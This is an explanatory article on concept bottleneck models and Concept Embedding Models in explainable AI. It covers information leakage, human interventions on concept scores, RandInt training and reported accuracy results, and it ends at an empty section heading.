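# Concept Embedding Models and Deep Concept Reasoners: accuracy gained and inspectability lost

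## Concept bottleneck models and what a person can inspect in them

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first estimates which of a fixed list of human-named properties, called concepts, are present in an input such as a photograph, and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. The design belongs to explainable AI, the part of machine learning that tries to let people examine a model's grounds for a decision. A person can read the concept estimates and overrule them, which an ordinary network does not allow. However, accuracy tends to suffer when the list leaves out something the answer depends on. Two later designs, the Concept Embedding Model of 2022 and the Deep Concept Reasoner of 2023, recover accuracy by representing each concept with a vector of numbers instead of a single number. Researchers disagree about how much a person can still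 inspect in these later designs.

### From a photograph to a species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Earlier systems for recognising faces and animals had used the same two steps, until end-to-end neural networks became more accurate. The paper's standard example uses the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, annotated with visible attributes. Koh and colleagues kept 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black, as the concepts.

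The model has two parts. A concept encoder, g, turns the photograph x into 112 numbers, one per attribute. A label predictor, f, turns those numbers into a prediction of the species, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). For each attribute, the model reports a concept score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the attribute is to be present. Almost any network can take this form if one layer is resized to have one neuron per concept and training penalizes each neuron for departing from its annotation. The model needs annotations only during training. For the birds, the encoder was Inception-v3, a standard image-recognition network, and the label predictor was a single linear layer, which scores each species by a weighted sum of the 112 numbers.

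The dataset's raw annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced each one with the majority vote within its species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they annotated every crow as having black wings. All training photographs of a species therefore share the same 112 values, which matters for almost every result on the dataset.

The two parts can learn in three ways. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the annotated concepts while the label predictor learns to predict species from the annotations themselves, and the two meet only when the finished model receives a new photograph. Sequential training begins with the same encoder, freezes it, and fits the label predictor to the encoder's outputs, errors included. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

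task loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the annotations. As λ shrinks towards zero, the annotations stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary network.

On the birds, the independent and sequential models named the wrong species for about 24% of test photographs, the joint model for 19.9%, and a standard network without concepts for 17.5%. Joint training closed most of the gap to the standard network, with λ at only 0.01. Koh and colleagues also graded the severity of knee osteoarthritis from 36,369 x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. On this task, all three kinds of bottleneck matched or slightly beat the standard network.

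### Reading, tracing and correcting

When the label predictor receives only the concept scores, the model has a scalar concept interface, and a person can do three things with it.

One way to inspect the model is to read its concept scores. A birder can compare the score for black wings with the photograph and see whether the encoder got it right. Average concept error on the birds was about 3%, which across 112 attributes comes to three or four wrong per photograph.

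A person can also trace a label back to the scores. If the label predictor is linear, each attribute contributes its weight times its value, so a person can list which attributes put "crow" ahead of "raven". This requires a simple predictor as well as readable inputs. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network as the label predictor for the x-rays, and the practical way to trace a grade in that case is to change a concept value and see how the output changes.

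Finally, a person can make an intervention by replacing a predicted concept value with the correct one, and the model then recomputes the label. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert doing this by substituting the annotated values. Correcting two concepts reduced the root mean square error on the x-ray task, where grades run from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. An intervention changes a number inside the model, so its effect on the label is not evidence about the knee. If swelling predicts arthritis without causing it, setting the swelling score to zero will lower the predicted grade, but treating the swelling would not change the arthritis.

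These uses can fail separately. A concept score may be accurate enough to read while the label predictor gives it a weight that no birder would. Correcting a score also requires the label predictor to treat the new value as the annotators meant it. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with λ too small, replacing its concept values with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly worse.

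### Hard scores, soft scores and logits

The word "score" covers several quantities that a label predictor might receive. A soft score is the probability itself, say 0.83. A hard score is that probability rounded to 0 or 1, usually with a threshold of 0.5. A logit ℓ is the unbounded number that the network converts to the probability with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 3 to about 0.95.

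The choice between passing logits and passing probabilities to the label predictor affects all three uses. Koh and colleagues passed logits in their sequential and joint bird models because training went better that way. But logits of 6 and 9 both display as a probability of 1.00, while the 9 contributes 1.5 times as much as the 6 to a linear label predictor's output. A person who reads the probabilities cannot see that difference. Logits also make correction awkward, because a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues instead used the 95th percentile of the logits seen in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they connected the label predictor to the probabilities, interventions worked better, but the species error without any intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

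### Completeness and the two kinds of leakage

Whether a bottleneck costs accuracy depends on how much the concepts reveal about the label, and mutual information gives a way to state this exactly. Write H(Y) for the entropy of the label Y, the average uncertainty about it before one has looked at anything, and H(Y | C) for the uncertainty that remains once one knows the concepts C. The mutual information is the reduction,

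I(Y; C) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

The mutual information I(Y; C) is zero when the concepts C carry no information about the label Y. The conditional mutual information I(Y; X | C) measures how much information the input X adds about the label once the concepts are known.

A set of concepts is complete when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the photograph adds almost no information about the species beyond the true concept values. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) turn this into a score, the ratio of I(Y; C) to the information about Y that the concepts and input hold together, which reaches 1 for a complete set. They count the 112 bird attributes as complete, largely because the majority vote gives every member of a species the same list of values, which nearly identifies the species. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of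 Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that incompleteness is the normal case, since annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every property that a future task will need. A model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will struggle, however well it predicts the other concepts. When fewer bird attributes were available in training, soft-score bottlenecks became less accurate, and independently trained ones lost more accuracy than those that let label information through.

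A model can escape this limit if its concept scores carry more than they should. Let Cᵢ be the true value of one concept and Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it. Espinosa Zarlenga sets out two forms of such leakage:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The representation reveals more about the label than the true concept value does.
- Interconcept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The representation reveals more about some other concept j than the true value does.

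The right-hand sides allow for real correlations between concepts. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so a score for black wings may carry some information about tail color, but no more than this correlation provides.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses a different quantity, I(Y; Ĉ | C), which is the information the whole set of representations adds about the label for someone who already knows all the true concepts. The two definitions can disagree. Suppose the score for wing colour also encodes beak shape, which is another annotated concept. The wing score then reveals more about the species than wing colour would, which counts as task leakage under the inequality. But it adds nothing for someone who knows all the true concepts, so I(Y; Ĉ | C) is zero. This quantity is suited to checking whether the model has bypassed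 its concept list, while the inequalities are more useful for interpreting a particular score.

### How a single number carries extra information

A single concept score between 0 and 1 can carry information besides the concept. Havasi and colleagues give a small example in which a classifier has the concepts "fur" and "tail", which are true of both cats and dogs. During joint training, the encoder can drift towards scoring fur slightly above tail for cats, and tail slightly above fur for dogs. Both scores stay high, so the concept loss hardly changes, and someone reading them would see fur and a tail in either case. But the label predictor can now separate the animals by comparing two scores that are supposed to be equivalent.

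Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the effect on the knee x-rays by training models with just one concept each. They compared each model with an oracle, a predictor that receives the true value of the same concept. If the bottleneck worked as intended, the model could hardly beat the oracle. The ten joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, against 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracles. The gap was widest for the tenth concept, where the oracle had an error of 0.80 and the joint model 0.44, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The independent and sequential models stayed close to their oracles. The sequential models' errors were equal to the oracle's or a little lower in all ten cases, a difference that Margeloiu and colleagues treated as parity.

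Sequential training also leaks. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Its two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a predictor using the true values could only guess, with 50% accuracy. They trained the encoder first, without the task labels, yet a label predictor trained on its soft scores reached 69%.

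A classifier's score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so two images that are both certainly not a 4 still get different scores if one resembles a 4 more than the other does. Those differences preserve part of the layout of the data, which carries information about many other properties, including parity. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same process as a projection of the data onto the few directions that the encoder's weights pick out, which keeps some of the original structure. Adding concepts increases the number of directions. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the digit concepts with random, meaningless ones, each defined by which side of a randomly placed plane an image fell on. With a hundred of these, soft scores gave 92% accuracy on a parity task and hard values gave 78%.

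High species accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the named concepts explain the species. Leakage also gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was "yes" when at least two of three independent binary concepts were true, but the model had neurons for only two of them. A model given only the actual values of those two concepts could reach an area under the ROC curve (a measure of ranking quality on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of at most 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept neurons also predicted the missing concept fairly well.

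### What hard scores and independent training block

The obvious way to reduce leakage is to combine hard scores with independent training. Hard scores are rounded to 0 or 1, so the label predictor receives 1 for both 0.91 and 0.96. Independent training fits the label predictor to true annotations, so it cannot learn a code hidden in the encoder's outputs. Havasi and colleagues use this combination as their leak-resistant baseline.

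Opinions differ on whether hard values fully prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even their random hard concepts held more information about the data than one might expect, and Makonnen and colleagues cite this as weak leakage. Under the inequalities above, it is hardly leakage, since those hard values were the true values of the random concepts. Hard values could still leak information if an encoder's mistakes follow a pattern. For example, if it wrongly predicts black wings mainly for one species, the error is informative about the label. A label predictor trained only on true annotations has not learned to use such a pattern.

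The remedy, a hard model, lowers species accuracy somewhat. In Havasi and colleagues' replication of the bird task, a soft joint model with λ at 0.01 named the species correctly for 82.1% of photographs, and the hard model for 79.5%. But the joint model got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of photographs, compared with 68.0% for the hard model. A buyer comparing species accuracy alone would choose the joint model and miss this difference.

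Independent training also does not guarantee that the encoder uses the relevant part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, and found that the score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird in both joint and independent models. The maps for leg colour did not highlight the leg. The researchers caution that saliency methods may be unsuitable for this purpose, but the finding is plausible because the majority vote gave each species one fixed set of attributes. An encoder can therefore match these annotations by recognising the species from any part of the picture.

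### Swapping parts between models

In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) test whether concept scores mean the same thing outside the model that produced them. They train several joint models from different random starting points, then connect the concept encoder of one to the label predictor of another. The hybrid should work about as well as the originals if a concept such as "black wings" has the same meaning in both models, but it should fail if each encoder and its predictor have learned an encoding specific to that pair.

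With λ at 1, accuracy on the birds fell from 70.7% with the original pairs to 70.2% with the swapped ones. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also varied λ on an artificial task in which models used ten concepts to sort pictures of coloured shapes into five classes.

| λ | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, swapped pairs | Concept scores agreeing with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
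| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At the lowest setting, the concept scores agree with the annotations about as often as coin flips would, and the swapped models' accuracy is close to that of guessing among five classes. Task accuracy, which developers usually watch, barely changes. Training one encoder with five label predictors at once, so that it can't rely on a code that works with only one of them, raised swapped accuracy at λ = 0.1 from 26% to 49%.

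The good result on birds deserves some caution. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did not lower λ there, whereas Koh and colleagues used 0.01 on the same dataset (the two weights may not be strictly comparable, since the losses can differ in scale). The test also cannot detect a fault that all the encoders share. If they all infer wing colour from the background, the parts will still swap well. Averages also hide disagreements about single birds. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, which the model called a shiny cowbird, five interchangeable encoders scored "grey legs" at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, so a person who saw only one of those scores could not have known it was arbitrary.

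### Adding unlabelled neurons

If scores leak because the concept list is too short, one remedy is to add neurons without annotations to the bottleneck, as the hybrid concept bottleneck model does. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) defines the hybrid bottleneck as k supervised concept neurons and γ unsupervised ones, all of which feed into the label predictor. The hope was that the extra neurons would carry the information missing from the named concepts and keep the named scores free of leakage.

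Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on their three-concept task, adding one free neuron for the concept without annotations. The free neuron did not reliably represent that concept from one training run to the next, and the two named neurons still encoded information about it. The training objective does not reward keeping each concept in its own neuron, since the label predictor does equally well whichever neurons encode the information.

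In the experiments of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, hybrid models matched the accuracy of networks without concepts, but correcting their concept scores had little effect on the label. Koh and colleagues had foreseen in 2020 that a person cannot isolate the effect of changing one concept when a side channel runs from the input to the label, because the side channel may carry information about the same concept. If the free neurons already identify the species, for example, correcting the wing colour does little to change the label.

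Extra capacity does not always have this effect. Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of binary latent variables to a bottleneck with hard scores. Interventions still worked, although on the birds, correcting the first one or two groups of attributes helped less than in a model trained on the full list. The hybrid model instead has soft named scores and continuous free neurons. The free neurons also belong to no particular concept, so a person cannot read them by name or correct them to a true value. Concept embeddings place the additional numbers inside the representation of each named concept.

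## How a Concept Embedding Model makes a prediction

A Concept Embedding Model (CEM) displays a score for every concept, as a scalar bottleneck does, and a person can overrule any score. Its label predictor, however, receives a vector for each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wanted the extra capacity of a hybrid bottleneck while still letting a corrected concept change the label.

### From photograph to concept score

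An image network first compresses the photograph x into a latent code h, a short list of numbers with no assigned meanings. All the concepts share this code. For each concept i, two small layers turn h into two vectors of length m:

cᵢ⁺ = a(Wᵢ⁺h + bᵢ⁺)

cᵢ⁻ = a(Wᵢ⁻h + bᵢ⁻)

The positive vector cᵢ⁺ represents the concept as present, and the negative vector cᵢ⁻ represents it as absent. The model learns the matrices W and offsets b, and a is the leaky ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers as they are and shrinks negative ones. The model computes both vectors for every photograph, so even a picture of a white gull produces a vector for "black wings, present". Both vectors vary from one photograph to another.

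A scoring function then joins the two vectors into one list of 2m numbers, takes a weighted sum and applies the sigmoid:

pᵢ = σ(s·[cᵢ⁺, cᵢ⁻] + b₀)

The result pᵢ is the concept score. To save parameters, all concepts share the same weights s and offset b₀. On the bird photographs, where m is 16, the same 33 numbers are used to score all 112 attributes. The layers that produce the vectors therefore have to express the evidence for black wings and for a hooked beak in the same format. Some later versions use separate parameters for each concept. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026), for example, keeps the original's 16-number vectors and linear label predictor but gives each concept its own scoring function.

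### From scores to a label

The model uses the score to blend the two vectors into one concept embedding:

ĉᵢ = pᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)cᵢ⁻

A concept's blended vector is almost identical to its positive vector when the score is near 1, and to its negative vector when the score is near 0. The model joins the k blended vectors end to end into a bottleneck of k × m numbers, and a linear label predictor computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each possible label.

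In the bird task, the bottleneck has 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers, and the label predictor has 358,400 weights for 200 species. A scalar bottleneck with a linear label predictor would need 22,400. The explanation shown to a person is still the list of 112 scores.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave the latent code the same length as each vector, 16 numbers. A layer with 16 inputs and 16 outputs can pass on everything it receives, and the leaky ReLU loses no information because it can be reversed. The architecture therefore lets a single positive vector, such as the one for black wings, carry everything the model has extracted from the photograph, including information unrelated to wings.

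### One concept worked through

Suppose a model has a single concept, vectors of length two and a yes-or-no label. For photograph A, the layers produce

c⁺ = (2, 0) and c⁻ = (0, 1).

Let the scoring weights be s = (1, 0, 0, 0.2), with no offset. The weighted sum is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2, and the sigmoid turns this into a concept score of 0.90. The blended vector is

ĉ = 0.9 × (2, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (1.8, 0.1).

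If the label predictor has weights w = (1, −1) and no offset, the label's logit is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.85.

Suppose a person looks at the photograph, sees that the concept is absent, and sets the score to 0. The blended vector becomes (0, 1), the logit becomes −1, and the probability of the label falls to about 0.27.

### What the training loss supervises

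All the parts train together on the same kind of loss as a joint concept bottleneck model, with λ again setting the weight of the concept loss. The concept loss is the cross-entropy between each score and its annotation. A concept with score p contributes −log p when its annotation is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set λ to 5 for the bird task and to 1 for their other tasks. Their published code defaults to 0.01, so the concept loss may have had very different weights in two models trained with the same package.

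The vectors enter the concept loss only through the score, which limits what the annotations can control. At each training step, the derivative of one concept's loss with respect to its joined vectors is

(p − t) × s.

The concept loss always pushes the joined vectors along s, whatever the photograph. With vectors of length 16, the joined list has 32 dimensions, so a change in any of the 31 directions perpendicular to s leaves both the score and the concept loss unchanged. The task loss can push the vectors in any direction that improves the label prediction.

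In the small example, suppose photograph B produces the same negative vector as photograph A, but its positive vector is (2, 4) instead of (2, 0). The scoring function gives the second entry a weight of zero, so the score is still 0.90 and the concept loss is identical. The blended vector becomes (1.8, 3.7), and the label's logit is −1.9. A person would see the same score for both photographs but opposite labels.

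Researchers disagree about whether to call these vectors supervised. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call each embedding a supervised vector and write that the concepts "supervise the whole concept embedding". Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, object that the loss supervises only the scores, so the vectors can carry any amount of information about the label as long as they also predict the concept. Both descriptions have some basis. Feedback from the concept annotations does reach both vectors and, through them, the latent code, but it constrains only what the scoring function uses. Parisini and colleagues' description is therefore more accurate about what else the vectors may contain.

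### How an intervention switches vectors

After a person corrects a concept's score to 1 or 0, the model blends that concept's vectors again using the new score. For example, if a concept has a score of 0.1 but a birder can see that it is present, the birder can correct the score to 1. The label predictor then receives only the positive vector, instead of one tenth of the positive vector plus nine tenths of the negative one.

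Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, write the rule as a change to the blending coefficient. Let μ be 1 for a concept that the person corrects and 0 for any other. The model then uses

r = μt + (1 − μ)p

in place of p. The same formula covers a scalar concept bottleneck model if one sets the positive vector to the single number 1 and the negative vector to the single number 0, since the blend is then just r.

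In a scalar model, the label predictor receives only the corrected value for that concept. In a CEM, the person chooses between two vectors that the network has computed from the photograph, and these may contain other information. If the positive vector for the wing concept also encodes something about the beak, correcting the wing score will pass that information to the label predictor too.

### RandInt

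A CEM trained in the ordinary way may be poorly prepared for this switch. Suppose the score for a photograph is close to 0 although the concept is present. The positive vector then contributes little to the blend, so the task loss does little to make it useful to the label predictor. When a person corrects the score to 1, the label predictor receives that vector at full weight.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore simulate interventions during training, a procedure called RandInt. For each concept in each training example, the model has an independent 0.25 probability of replacing the predicted score with the annotated value. On the bird images, it replaces an average of 28 of the 112 scores per example. In the formula for r, μ becomes the result of a weighted coin toss. The concept loss still uses the predicted scores. After training, the model blends the embeddings using the predicted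 scores unless a person intervenes.

The effect on learning is visible in the derivatives. Let g be the derivative of the task loss with respect to the blended vector. The feedback that reaches the two vectors and the score through the blend is:

| | Ordinary step | RandInt step, concept present | RandInt step, concept absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive vector | p × g | g | 0 |
| Negative vector | (1 − p) × g | 0 | g |
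| Concept score | g·(c⁺ − c⁻) | 0 | 0 |

In a RandInt step, the task loss updates only the vector that matches the annotation and does not adjust the score. In an ordinary step, the task loss can raise or lower a score just because doing so helps predict the label, which is how joint training distorts scores in a scalar model. RandInt prevents this a quarter of the time.

RandInt has the largest effect when the score is wrong. If a concept is present and its score is 0.9, the positive vector receives 90% of the task feedback in ordinary training and 92.5% on average with RandInt, assuming g stays the same. If the score is 0.1, the vector's share rises from 10% to 32.5%.

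Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose the probability of 0.25 from an experiment on the birds. As they raised the probability, accuracy without interventions fell slightly while the benefit of interventions grew, levelling off at around 0.25. RandInt adds negligible computation because it needs only a random mask over the scores. They compare it to dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, because each random choice of concepts amounts to training a slightly different model with the same weights.

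Applying RandInt to ordinary scalar bottlenecks helped a little on the bird dataset but hurt on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with two of the eight attributes that determined the label withheld. In a scalar model, the substituted 0 or 1 has no connection to the encoder, so the task loss can't improve that concept's representation during the step, whereas in a CEM it can still improve the matching vector.

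A side effect of that advantage is that the vector matching the annotation is trained more to predict the label than the other vector, so it may come to carry more information about the label. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on two of five datasets, including the birds dataset, and it was stronger with more RandInt and a larger λ. Correcting a concept may therefore improve the label prediction partly by selecting the better-trained vector, rather than only by supplying the right concept value.

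*Learning to Receive Help* criticizes RandInt for other reasons. The penalty for a wrong label is the same however many true values the model has received, so training does not specifically reward doing better with more help. RandInt also treats every concept as equally likely to be corrected, whereas a person with limited time would start with the most informative ones. The proposed replacement learns which concepts to select for correction and penalizes errors more heavily after a series of corrections. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still uses plain RandInt, along with the switch between vectors, in a model that divides concepts into sub-concepts.

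### Weights that change with the input

With a linear label predictor, one can rewrite a CEM's output in terms of its concept scores. Let wᵢ be the part of the label predictor's weights that multiplies concept i's vector, for one label, and let b be that label's bias. The logit is

z = b + Σᵢ wᵢ·ĉᵢ.

Substituting the formula for the blend gives

z = b + Σᵢ wᵢ·(pᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)cᵢ⁻),

and collecting the terms that contain pᵢ gives

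z = (b + Σᵢ wᵢ·cᵢ⁻) + Σᵢ pᵢ × wᵢ·(cᵢ⁺ − cᵢ⁻).

This is exactly an intercept plus a weighted sum of the scores. The intercept is the logit when every concept is set to absent. The weight on a score, wᵢ·(cᵢ⁺ − cᵢ⁻), is the change in the logit when that concept goes from absent to present. Replacing a score p with a corrected value t therefore changes the logit by (t − p) times the weight, and the effects of several corrections add up. In photograph A, correcting the score from 0.9 to 0 changed the logit by (0 − 0.9) × 3 = −2.7, from 1.7 to −1.

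If the vectors were the same for every photograph, the intercept and the weights would be constants, and the CEM would reduce to a linear model of its concept scores. A person could then list once and for all how much black wings count towards "crow". But the vectors come from the latent code, so the intercept and the weights both vary with the input. The two photographs from the example show the result:

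| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive vector | (2, 0) | (2, 4) |
| Negative vector | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Concept score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Intercept | −1 | −1 |
| Weight on the score | 3 | −1 |
| Label logit | 1.7 | −1.9 |
| Logit after setting the score to 0 | −1 | −1 |

The concept counts for the label in photograph A and against it in photograph B. The intercept is the same in both cases here, but it can also vary. For the bird dataset, the intercept is the sum of 112 terms, each computed from the photograph, so the model could predict different species for two photographs with identical scores and weights.

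Someone with access to the vectors can calculate the weights for any one photograph. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) builds a model around this idea. It computes each label as a weighted sum of concept scores, with weights that a network predicts from the concept embeddings for that input. The paper presents this as keeping the interpretability of a standard bottleneck locally, meaning for one input at a time, which is a fair description of the arithmetic. A birder could see that black wings contributed 2.7 to the logit in this photograph, but not why the network produced a weight of 3 rather than −1.

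The rewriting also depends on the label predictor being linear. The published code lets a developer substitute a network with hidden layers, and the effect of correcting one concept can then depend on the values of the others.

In the extreme case, a model could learn identical positive and negative vectors for every concept. The concept loss could still be low, because the scoring function could read accurate scores from those vectors. But every weight on a score would be zero and the intercept alone would determine the prediction, so the model would be an ordinary network with an accurate list of concepts displayed beside it. Without RandInt, training does little to discourage this, because the model computes the scores from the same vectors, and the scores add no information about the photograph. RandInt makes it useful to learn different vectors, because it sometimes replaces a score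 with the annotated value, which the model may not have been able to predict. Parisini and colleagues note that CEMs trained without RandInt typically respond only mildly to corrections.

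## How much accuracy concept embeddings add, and why

A scalar bottleneck can predict labels badly even when its concept scores are accurate. The label predictor may be too simple to combine the concepts as the task requires, or the list of concepts may be too incomplete for any predictor to work out the label. Concept embeddings help in both cases, but only an incomplete list requires information beyond the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the CEM in 2022 on five tasks that differ in how much each cause contributes.

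### A label predictor that is too simple

In the XOR task, each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. A concept is present when its number exceeds 0.5, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of the two concepts is present. The concepts are complete because together they determine the label.

A linear label predictor still fails. Its logit, b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂, should be positive for the concept values (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the logits in each pair add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, which cannot be both positive and negative. With true concept values, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the logit is zero in all four cases, which amounts to guessing.

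The formula c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ gives the exclusive-or of two binary concepts, and a predictor with one hidden layer can learn an equivalent. A CEM can compute it with a linear label predictor because the weights on the concept scores vary with the input. The weight on the first score can be positive when the second concept is absent and negative when it is present.

### Concepts that leave the label open

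The Trigonometric task starts from three numbers drawn from a normal distribution, h₁, h₂ and h₃. The model receives seven features computed from them with sines, cosines and squares. Each concept records whether one of the three numbers is positive, and the label records whether h₁ + h₂ is positive. If h₁ and h₂ have the same sign, the concepts determine the label. If the signs differ, the label depends on which number is further from zero, which the concepts do not show. Someone who knows only the true concepts can therefore predict the label correctly about 75% of the time.

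Soft scores can supply the missing information. Suppose h₁ is 3 and h₂ is −1, and the encoder applies the sigmoid to each, giving scores of 0.95 and 0.27. Two such scores sum to more than 1, as these do, exactly when h₁ + h₂ is positive. A linear predictor can use this sum, although the scores then carry more information than the yes-or-no concepts do.

The Dot task is designed so that this kind of soft score does not help. The model receives the sum and difference of two random arrows in the plane, v₁ and v₂. The first concept records whether v₁ points within 90 degrees of the direction (1, 1), and the second whether v₂ points within 90 degrees of (−1, −1). The label is "yes" when the angle between v₁ and v₂ is less than 90 degrees.

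Let v₁ be (3, −2). The label is "yes" if v₂ is also (3, −2) and "no" if v₂ is (−2, 3). Both values of v₂ extend equally far along the reference direction, so even an exact measure of that distance would give them the same score. The missing information is in the perpendicular direction. The true concepts again allow at most 75% accuracy, because two random vectors on the same side of a line are within 90 degrees of each other three times out of four.

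CelebA tests the same problem on photographs of faces. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took the eight most evenly balanced attributes in the dataset and made each of their 256 combinations a separate class. They supplied six as concepts and withheld two. Knowing all six concepts still leaves four possible classes. A prediction with seven of the eight attributes right counts as wrong, so accuracy is low for every model.

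The fifth task is the bird dataset with all 112 concepts, which form a complete list.

### The 2022 results

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting points. Within a task, all the models used the same kind of encoder and a single linear layer to predict labels. The hybrid models had as many bottleneck neurons as the CEM, and the network without concepts was a hybrid model with the concept loss switched off. The scalar models had one neuron per concept, so their bottlenecks were far narrower than the CEM's (2 neurons against 256 on Dot). The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

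| Task | Hard scores | Soft scores | Hybrid | CEM | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 51.33 | 51.42 | 99.23 | 99.17 | 99.33 |
| Trigonometric | 77.77 | 98.37 | 98.67 | 98.43 | 98.47 |
| Dot | 48.00 | 48.17 | 96.67 | 97.13 | 97.57 |
| Birds | 67.11 | 72.98 | 70.70 | 77.11 | 73.41 |
| CelebA | 24.23 | 25.07 | 30.24 | 30.63 | 26.80 |

The CEM's lead over the scalar models was largest on Dot, at about 49 points. (The paper's text gives this lead as up to 45 points. It also gives the CEM's lead over the network without concepts on CelebA as 5 points, but the table gives 3.8.) Average concept accuracy was similar across the models on each task, so better concept predictions are unlikely to explain the differences.

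On the Trigonometric task, the soft-score model did as well as the CEM, which shows that incomplete concepts don't necessarily hurt a scalar model if its scores can carry the missing information. The CEM's advantage on the birds is less certain than the averages suggest, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (75.9% to 78.1% for the CEM and 70.4% to 76.3% for the soft-score model).

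The CelebA result is surprising, because the network without concepts had the same capacity and no bottleneck. The concept annotations probably helped the model learn. The training set had only about 46 photographs per class, and a model can learn from the annotations that many classes share attributes. The hybrid model gained almost as much, so the benefit does not depend on having two vectors per concept. The hybrid and the CEM were within half a point of each other on every task except the birds, where the hybrid's results varied widely between runs. The main reason to prefer the CEM over the hybrid is therefore how it responds to interventions.

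Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained models on the birds with random subsets of the concepts. The scalar models lost accuracy with fewer concepts, while the CEM and the hybrid lost hardly any. With 28 of the 112 concepts, the CEM named 76.8% of species correctly, compared with 77.1% with all 112, and the hybrid reached 77.2%. Accuracy levelled off once each concept's vector had around 8 to 16 numbers, and with only 2 the CEM was less than 1.5 points behind a network without concepts.

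### The information-plane analysis

To explain these results, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used the information plane, a plot of what a layer retains after each training epoch. One axis shows I(X; Ĉ), the mutual information between the input and the bottleneck, and the other shows I(Ĉ; Y), the mutual information between the bottleneck and the label. The researchers expected a narrow scalar bottleneck to discard information about the input as it learned the concepts, and a wide one to keep it.

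The plots matched this expectation. In the CEM and the hybrid, information about the input rose throughout training. In the hard-score and soft-score models it rose at first and then fell, and the researchers offered this fall as a plausible explanation for those models' lower accuracy.

The estimates, however, depend heavily on the method. A network's activations are a fixed function of its input, so the mutual information between the two is in principle infinite when both are continuous. To get a finite number, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the activations, so that two inputs count as distinguishable only if their activations are far apart relative to the noise. They acknowledge that the amount of noise and the width of the layer both affect the estimate, and to compensate they set the noise variance to one hundredth of the layer's width.

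This procedure can make a scalar model appear to lose information that it still has. Concept training pushes soft scores towards 0 and 1, so inputs with the same concept values get similar scores. On Dot the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14, which makes scores of 0.96 and 0.99 almost indistinguishable. But the label predictor receives the scores without noise and can still use such small differences. A CEM's activations have no upper limit, so training can spread them further apart.

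The network without concepts is another problem for the explanation. Its information about the input also fell during training, yet it reached 97.6% on Dot. A model can discard much of its input and still predict well if it keeps what matters for the label. The information plane is therefore compatible with the idea that embeddings carry missing information, but experiments that change only the concept list test that idea more directly.

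### Later tests with incomplete concept lists

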